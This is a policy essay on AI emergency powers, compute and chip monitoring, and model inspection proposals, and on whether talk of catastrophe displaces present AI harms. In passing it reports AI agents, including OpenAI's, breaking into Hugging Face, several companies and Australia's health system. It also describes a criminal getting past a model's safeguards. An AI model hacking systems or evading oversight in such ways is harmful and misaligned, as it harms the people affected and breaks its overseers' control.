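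The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate above, those chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule is meant to keep computing power from foreign rivals, but data centres now have to collect much of the information that an official looking for frontier training runs would want.

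### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act, also an export measure, would require checks on the chips themselves. The Senate version gave exporters 180 days to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location and required reports of any chip found in the wrong place, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that a House committee approved its own version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. By November the Senate had added the measure to its annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

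In early December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to keep the Act in the final defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Act would now let exporters monitor their inventory instead of tracking location.

A server at a known place can verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less than 100 miles away. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, supports the Act and says that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives the best accuracy as about 20 miles, a figure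 it attributes to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That would distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always from Singapore.

A chip's location reveals little about what it is doing. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. He also thinks smugglers could disable or fool the location checks while honest companies paid for them. Hoefer and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* both warn that the tracking features would give hackers a new way in.

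Nvidia made the security argument most forcefully. In its 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that no chip should contain a hidden means of disabling it, and pointed out that its own chips run hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company published the statement in English and Chinese after Chinese regulators had summoned it over possible tracking features in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese buyers.

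Still, its argument is good against a remote off switch, because anyone who stole access to the switch could turn off the scanners too. It is much weaker against timing a reply, which can't turn anything off. Nvidia itself now requires something similar. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software collects data about the chips, including their location, and sends it to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says that the software only reads this data and that outsiders can inspect its code. Nvidia can therefore deny having built a back door, but it will find it harder to argue that tracking is impractical.

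### Inside the laboratories

None of these records shows whether a model is dangerous. Somebody has to examine the model to learn that, and two proposals from 2025 would give the government the right to do so.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not release the model, even as open weights, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill had not become law by February 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then.

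In Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". That overstates what the text allows, because a developer has to take part in the tests but not pass them. However, the Secretary of Energy decides which information the programme needs, so a Secretary who wanted to delay a release could keep asking for more. The bill also has no rules on how the department must guard a model's weights or which other agencies may see them.

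In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that officials inspect a model mainly after something has gone wrong. Before releasing a model, the developer would argue in a "national security case", a type of safety case, that the model doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. A government agency would then have "intelligence-gathering" authority to find the cause.

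In Ortega's example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The agency obtains all the criminal's prompts, the model's answers and its written reasoning. The agency also gets partial access to the model's internal workings, which helps it learn how the criminal got past the safeguards.

This power is broader than it looks. Officials would investigate only after an incident, but Ortega deliberately counts near misses. He says that if a criminal used a model to help a novice spread malware, this would weaken the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Such incidents probably happen often when a model has hundreds of millions of users. He also leaves open how developers would discover incidents, and whether they should monitor their users' conversations to find them. Developers that didn't would miss many incidents, so the duty to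 report could easily become a reason to read private messages.

### One rented training run

Suppose all these rules and proposals are in force, and a Canadian startup rents 30,000 chips from a Malaysian company that resells an American cloud provider's capacity. The startup uses the chips to train a model to sell to Americans.

| Who | What they learn | Source of the duty or power |
|---|---|---|
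| The Malaysian reseller | The startup's identity and owners, and how many chips it uses | 2024 proposal and 2026 rule |
| The chip supplier | Whether the reseller checks its customers, and whether any have restricted owners | 2026 rule |
| Nvidia | Where the chips are and whether they are genuine | Fleet Intelligence |
| Commerce Department | Who received the chips, and that a foreigner is training a large model that could help with cyberattacks | 2026 rule and 2024 proposal |
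| Energy Department | The code, training data and weights, if it asks | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill |
| An incident agency | What users typed and how the model answered, after an incident | Ortega's proposal |

Only the last two could find out whether the model is dangerous. From the outside, training a model to design medicines looks much like training one to break into banks. Officials can therefore use compute monitoring to decide where to look, but they still need more intrusive powers to determine whether a model is dangerous. Monitoring OpenAI's chips probably would not have helped in July, because it would have shown only the heavy use that is normal for a large AI company.

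The startup could also split its work among three cloud companies, so that none of them saw more than a third of it. To catch this, the government would have to combine the companies' reports in a central database.

### The normalization argument

Critics worry that people will come to accept this kind of surveillance because they are used to it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

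1. Monitoring that a government builds for rare emergencies becomes routine.
2. Its scope widens as computing gets cheaper and thresholds fall.
3. Researchers who know that officials may be watching censor themselves.
4. So emergency powers over AI lead to lasting surveillance of ordinary research.

The premise about routine is well supported. Nvidia introduced its tracking software in December 2025 as a voluntary tool for managing data centres. Within a year, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia required cloud companies in the region to use the software to become official partners. Nvidia made this change without a declared emergency, although Congress was pressing it over smuggling.

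Hawley and Blumenthal's bill provides for routine monitoring. Its testing programme would end after seven years, but within 360 days the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware and cloud computing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* connects this to growing interest in "circuit breakers" based on computing power. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) predicted that the bill's duty to provide information would "morph into an active regulatory effort", which is close to what the sponsors intended.

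Routine monitoring can be acceptable. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. Federal inspectors can also make unannounced visits to laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Both are permanent responses to rare disasters, and hardly anyone thinks they have ended free research in physics or biology. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because a chatbot's records, unlike a reactor's, contain millions of private conversations.

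### A threshold that stays where it is

A fixed threshold covers more developers every year, even if no official ever lowers it. Suppose that five developers can afford a run of 10^26 operations today, that the price of computing halves every two years, and that each halving doubles the number who can pay:

| Year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 | Developers above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
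| 2026 | $140 million | 5 | 50 |
| 2030 | $35 million | 20 | 200 |
| 2034 | $9 million | 80 | 800 |
| 2036 | $4 million | 160 | 1,600 |

To keep the number at five, Congress would have to double the threshold every two years, until it reached about 3.2 × 10^27 in 2036. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require a new act of Congress for every change. This stops an official from quietly lowering the threshold, but the programme would also expand whenever Congress did nothing. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it lets an official raise the threshold.

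Supporters can reply that the extra developers deserve attention, because a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2036, and better training methods will probably let developers get more out of the same computation. That is true, but defences will also have improved by then. Inspecting the 160th company to train such a model achieves very little if anyone can download an equally capable one.

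There is less evidence that governments lower thresholds. The main American proposals have mostly stayed at 10^26 since 2023, apart from the disputed draft that David Sacks attacked in October. The November export rule is a better example of expansion, but it didn't involve a training threshold. BIS had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the new rule appears to claim authority over that service, and the bureau had earlier lobbied Congress for a law granting that authority. Critics who watch only a statute's threshold may miss officials reinterpreting its other provisions.

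### Whether researchers would censor themselves

People do seem to avoid lawful activities when they think the government is watching. Jonathon Penney's 2016 study "Chilling Effects" found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell sharply after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. But a researcher whose career depends on a project will not give it up as easily as someone gives up reading an encyclopedia article. Employees of the largest laboratories also already work under confidentiality rules and monitoring by their employers.

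Independent safety researchers have more to fear from monitoring. Someone testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison asks much the same questions as someone who intends to make one. If developers must report such conversations and an agency may read them, some researchers will choose another subject, and the public will learn less about which safeguards fail. Parliament or Congress could protect researchers by letting them register their tests in advance. Secrecy rules for research would burden researchers more, and in the United States they might be a prior restraint on speech.

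Companies may censor themselves too. Ortega admits that his proposal would reward developers for making as few claims as possible in their national security cases, because an incident could contradict any claim they make. He suggests that the agency review each document before release and insist on certain broad claims. That might help, but an engineer who knows that inspectors can read internal messages may still keep a worry to herself, and officials would then lose some of the information they most wanted.

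### Watching less

Supporters of compute monitoring have thought about most of these dangers. In "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that governments can use chips to see who is building powerful AI, because few companies make them and a large training run needs so many. They also warn that monitoring could expose private or commercial information, and that control over chips could concentrate power. They recommend excluding small-scale computing, revising thresholds over time and giving companies procedural protections. The Commerce Department's cloud proposal, published a few weeks earlier, would not exclude small-scale computing.

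Better technology could reduce how much officials see. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that location checks protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". A timing-based location check reveals nothing about what a chip is computing. But whoever keeps the results will have a map of the world's AI data centres, and the check can't stop them from misusing it.

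A more ambitious idea is to verify training runs without copying them. In a 2023 paper, "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?", Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally record a kind of fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer keeps a full record of the run. An inspector later collects the fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer has to show that its record would produce them. A developer that had secretly used the chips for a bigger run would find this very hard.

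A privacy-preserving verification system could show that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations without the developer handing over the model's weights. A Secretary using the FRONTIER Act would also need to know whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent, which the system could not show. Such verification is therefore better suited to enforcing a limit on computation than to deciding whether there is an emergency.

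Supporters can also point out that few developers train models at this scale. If there are only about five, inspecting them closely need not affect a student with a laptop, or even a university with a few hundred chips. This is a strong defense of registers and inspections but a weaker defense of identity checks, which are meant to find companies that officials don't already know about. Such a company would still have to rent or buy tens of thousands of chips, though, so its suppliers could find it without asking small customers for identification.

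## Whether emergency talk displaces present harms

AI ethics scholars argue that while politicians worry about how to stop a future AI from killing everyone, too few of them do anything about the harm AI systems are already causing. Most objections to emergency powers concern what officials might do with them, but this one applies even if officials never use them.

The complaint combines three claims, which need different evidence:

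- Emergency talk takes public attention away from present harms. Researchers can test this with surveys and experiments.
- Emergency talk uses up legislators' time and public money. The evidence for this would come from hearings, laws and budgets.
- Emergency talk gives authority to agencies that cause some of the harms. Judging this means looking at which agencies would gain power and how they already use AI.

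The claims about attention and time hold only if attention and time are scarce. A senator who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on hiring software, but a voter can worry about both. So emergency talk probably displaces present harms more from committee schedules than from public concern.

### The ethics scholars' case

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. The four had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

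They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic images and text so that people can recognise them. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, and that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They said that companies exploit workers and take people's data to build their products, that synthetic media reproduce oppression and pollute public information, and that a few people are gaining power at everyone else's expense. They wanted the law to require companies to disclose their training data and to hold them responsible for what their systems produce.

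Another argument in the statement is that people who think of a program as a powerful mind may hold it responsible for what it does and forget the company that built it. Nathalie Maréchal, a policy researcher at Northeastern University, made a similar point on Bender and Hanna's podcast, in the episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (2026). She said that people who negotiate over nuclear weapons never suppose that the bombs make decisions.

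That warning about language is reasonable, but it is a weak objection to the emergency bills themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary would serve an order on a company, which would pay the penalty for breaking it.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argued that the technical research then dominating AI safety was inadequate. They argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit both current and future dangers. This means studying an AI system together with the wider social systems it is part of, as Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*.

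A technical test of a program that ranks job applicants might establish that the program follows its instructions. A sociotechnical study would also look at whether recruiters ever overrule the ranking and what a rejected applicant can do about the decision.

Lazar and Nelson object mainly to a narrow idea of safety and to the people who get to define it. A government could meet their objection without giving up its concern about catastrophe. The 2023 statement's objection would be harder to meet this way, because the statement called the catastrophic risks hypothetical and the "powerful digital minds" imaginary.

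Gebru has since put more weight on the companies' motives. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports her view that AI executives advertise faulty products as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Her view fits OpenAI's June blueprint, which would let officials test a model but not block it. It fits Dario Amodei's November proposals less well, because he asked Congress to require audits and give the government power to halt a model.

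Other critics still make the original complaint. The AI Now Institute and two partners produced the series *Reframing Impact* for India's AI summit in February 2026 to show the limits of the current AI debate. The series included Gebru's *Frugal AI* (2026). *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis mainly an "ideological distraction". It argues that none of the developments the thesis depends on, such as AI that keeps improving itself without human help, had appeared by 2025.

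Its evidence ends before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. More importantly, showing that a danger is unreal does not show that it distracts anyone from present harms. People who stopped worrying about superintelligence might turn to discrimination in hiring, or to something unrelated to AI. A real danger can also distract, as when a town fighting a flood neglects its schools.

### Public attention

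In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. The advice assumes that talk of doomsday makes people care less about today's risks. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this assumption.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They publicly registered their hypotheses before each experiment so they could not choose a hypothesis to suit the results.

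Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines about AI in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect participants' answers. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

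The headlines about extinction did raise people's fear of extinction. In the first and third experiments, participants rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the critics are right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
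|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

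The adjusted *p* is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The one decrease, in perceived impact in the second experiment, narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance and is the only sign of the distraction that critics fear. The third experiment did not reproduce it. The third experiment's result deserves more trust because it had more participants, and each of them rated all the statements about each kind of outcome instead of only one.

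Participants in the third experiment also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that reading a few stories about extinction does not make people indifferent to bias or misinformation, but weaker evidence about the effect of reading such stories for years. Hoes and Gilardi also finished their fieldwork two years before AI agents at several companies began breaking into other people's computers.

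The design also doesn't test whether coverage of extinction displaces coverage of present harms. Hoes and Gilardi gave people extra headlines without removing any, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story off it. Readers might then hear less about discrimination, even if they say they care about it just as much when asked.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes heavy coverage of extinction warnings in September 2026, after a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. When Geoffrey Hinton told a BBC interviewer that a risk above 10 percent within a decade was "not unreasonable", she replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The essay criticizes journalists for treating people in the industry as the experts and either ignoring critics or putting them in a "sceptics box". That criticism may be fair,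 but it concerns which experts reporters believe. Evidence of displacement would have to show that stories about present harms became rarer.

A survey experiment is even weaker evidence about legislatures. A voter can rate two dangers equally high, but a party leader has to decide which bill gets a vote, and lobbyists, donors and committee chairs influence that decision. Public concern doesn't reliably produce laws either. Sanders told the Senate that 81 percent of Americans think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI, according to Yeni Şafak, yet his bill has been stuck in committee since September.

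### Legislative time and money

An obvious test for displacement would be to sort AI hearings and laws by subject and check whether the share about present harms fell as warnings of catastrophe became more prominent. The result could still mislead, because a legislature may lose interest in discrimination for unrelated reasons, such as a change of majority.

In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer held nine AI Insight Forums to educate senators. When Sanders claimed that the Senate had held no serious discussion of existential risk, the critics Bender and Hanna pointed out that one of the forums was entirely about it. They are right to correct him, but one forum in nine did not displace much discussion of present harms.

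The American emergency bills have not advanced far enough to take up much floor time, but they do occupy the staff who draft them and the advocacy groups that read them. A small civil-rights organisation may have only one person who understands AI. If she spends a month on kill switches, she isn't working on software that decides who gets housing. This displacement is plausible but would be hard to measure.

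MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* reports Gebru's related complaint that the time between a company's technical announcement and a bill from Sanders keeps shrinking, and that the hurry produces badly written laws. The bills do have drafting faults, but haste is a different problem from displacement, because a bill that a senator writes in a week takes less time from other work than one that takes a year.

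Legislators can also consider present harms and catastrophic risks together. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords discussed extinction as well as child abuse images and disinformation. It found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, but it also said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe and noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

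The case that emergency talk displaces present harms is somewhat stronger for funding. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) notes that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI has offered grants for similar work since 2023, and governments, companies and charities jointly back Britain's Alignment Project.

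These sums show what funders care about, but not that anyone working on discrimination lost a grant. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have given the money to pandemic prevention. Public money is a better example, because ministers have to choose among uses of it. Lazar and Nelson mention the £100 million that Britain put into a taskforce on large AI models in 2023. But a government unconcerned about existential risk might have spent that sum on hospitals, or on making AI companies more competitive.

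The closest thing to a direct trade-off happened inside the companies. Lazar and Nelson observed that the largest AI developers were reportedly investing heavily in safety research even as they cut "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harms from current products. The same managers made both decisions, but a company might cut those teams just to save money, in which case it would have cut them whatever its researchers believed about superintelligence.

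Maréchal told Bender and Hanna that effective altruists, many of whom rank extinction among the most important problems, were funding congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, which gave progressives a motive to ally with them. But money also comes from people who want to hear less about any harm from AI. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, for example, helped launch a network to oppose strict state AI laws.

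### Agencies that already use AI on the public

In June 2026, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity about how American security agencies use AI. He said the Pentagon was adopting AI models without the rigorous testing that earlier administrations had required (Guariglia, 2026).

In his account, secrecy gets worse when the government buys AI from private companies, because official secrecy and trade secrecy then both cover the same system. Someone the system has wronged may be unable to find out what data it used, or even that the government used it. Independent auditors have the same difficulty, so the system's mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time.

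AI also makes surveillance cheap. Following one person used to take many officers, and the expense kept police from following most people. Guariglia gives the example of a model that infers which mosque someone attends from their visits to the mosque's website, their reactions to its posts and their phone's location during services. An official could use it on thousands of people without grounds to suspect any of them. If the model is wrong, an official short of time may approve its conclusion without checking.

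Guariglia shows that the agencies need stricter limits, but he blames their conduct on the wish for a strategic advantage and lobbying by companies that sell AI, not on talk of an AI emergency. President Biden's memorandum on using commercial AI for national security dates from October 2024, well before the kill-switch bills. Khlaaf and Myers West do argue that speculation about existential risk has helped to justify the faster adoption of military AI, though fear of China probably did more.

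Even if emergency talk did not cause the problem, an emergency law could add to these agencies' power. This worry applies most clearly to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department enforces immigration law. The 2023 statement listed immigrants who face "digital border walls" among the people AI already harms. The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Commerce Secretary, who has far less to do with policing.

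An official with the power to suspend a model could use it to pressure a company into helping with surveillance, even though the power doesn't itself authorize spying. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began partly because the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance, and a company that feared losing its main product might give in to such a demand. The FRONTIER Act's narrow definition of catastrophe and its hearing would make the threat less credible, which is one more reason to prefer a strict trigger for emergency powers.

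Guariglia identifies another conflict of interest. When an intelligence agency discovers a security hole, it can report the hole so that someone fixes it, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The National Security Agency kept one called EternalBlue secret, and hostile states and criminals later found and used it. An agency that does this might want to keep a model that finds security holes off the market while its own staff use it. Officials without a spying role would be better placed to judge whether such a model is an emergency.

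He proposes requiring warrants for government purchases of personal data, reforming the law that lets the government search Americans' messages without a warrant, and promptly repairing government computer systems. He opposes "extraordinary government interventions" such as limits on which models a company may release, and says that securing government systems can deal effectively with the new risks. Five weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a private company. Better-protected government computers would not have prevented that attack.

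Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports a similar warning from Gebru. She told CNN that when people think about AI only in terms of national security, decisions can disappear from public debate and discrimination fades into the background. Her warning is about an exclusive focus on security, and a legislature can give one agency a narrow emergency power while leaving discrimination to courts and civil-rights regulators.

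### Joining the two agendas

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe also want action on present harms and see no need to choose between the two. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) supports this view by arguing that bias, misinformation and privacy belong within AI safety, and that people should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

This proposal has critics on the other side. Mike Solana, a vice president of the investment firm Founders Fund, complained in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that "obviously there is a difference" between protecting civilisation and adjusting the variety of people in AI-generated pictures. He fears, in effect, that attention to present harms will displace attention to existential ones. Both sides could be right about their own budgets, because when a fund's name is vague, whoever argues best can get a share of the money.

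Sanders is the most prominent politician to combine the two agendas. In a December 2026 speech, he warned about threats to jobs and privacy as well as extinction. The speech was a securitizing move, but it asked Congress for ordinary legislation. He has also introduced a bill for public ownership of AI and proposed a moratorium on data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*.

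The ethics scholars answer that talk of emergency dominates even when present harms are mentioned. Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, said that at an event Sanders hosted in April 2026 on "the existential threat of AI", he made asides about data centres and labour, "but then he focuses primarily on the doomerism." Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society had earlier made a similar point about a speech by Vice President Kamala Harris. He wrote in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) that she named harms to individuals and communities, yet still built policy around the idea of "safe AI".

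Sanders's speeches give the answer some support. In December 2025 he asked the Senate who would be in charge of an AI world, and spoke mostly about billionaires and work. Common Dreams' *‘Who Will Be in Charge?’* reports his estimate that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, including those of 40 percent of registered nurses. A year later he called the future of the human race his greatest concern, and asked for legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

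A pause might save some nurses' jobs by delaying the systems that would replace them, but it would not help a nurse whom existing software has wrongly rejected for a job.

However, AI agents broke into several companies between the two speeches, and Sanders may have changed his emphasis in response. He also didn't drop the earlier subject. A few weeks before the April event, he held a press conference with union leaders, which Maréchal attended and thought "really on point" apart from a few remarks about doom. And if there is a substantial chance that AI will kill everyone, extinction ought to dominate the discussion. The complaint that it does therefore depends on how strong the evidence of risk is, which the critics often treat as settled.

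Some harms now belong to both the present-harms agenda and the emergency agenda. Sanders told the Senate that, according to the Australian prime minister, an OpenAI agent had hacked the country's health system. Patients whose records were exposed suffered a present harm, and an emergency order might stop harms of that kind.

Discrimination and exploitation are different because they build up gradually. No official will find that biased hiring software has become an imminent catastrophe, since each rejected applicant loses one job and few learn why. An emergency power can't help these people, however well Congress drafts it. They need standing rules, such as a right to an explanation and bias audits.

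Congress could put rules on present harms in the same bill as the emergency power. The FRONTIER Act already provides for an official who reads audits and a channel for reporting incidents, and both could cover discrimination at modest extra cost. However, the bill's size thresholds would miss most companies that sell hiring software. Negotiators might also drop the rules on present harms to win votes for the emergency power. Sanders could guard against this when he reintroduces his bill in January by adding duties on hiring and surveillance software that take effect immediately and do not depend on the ban.
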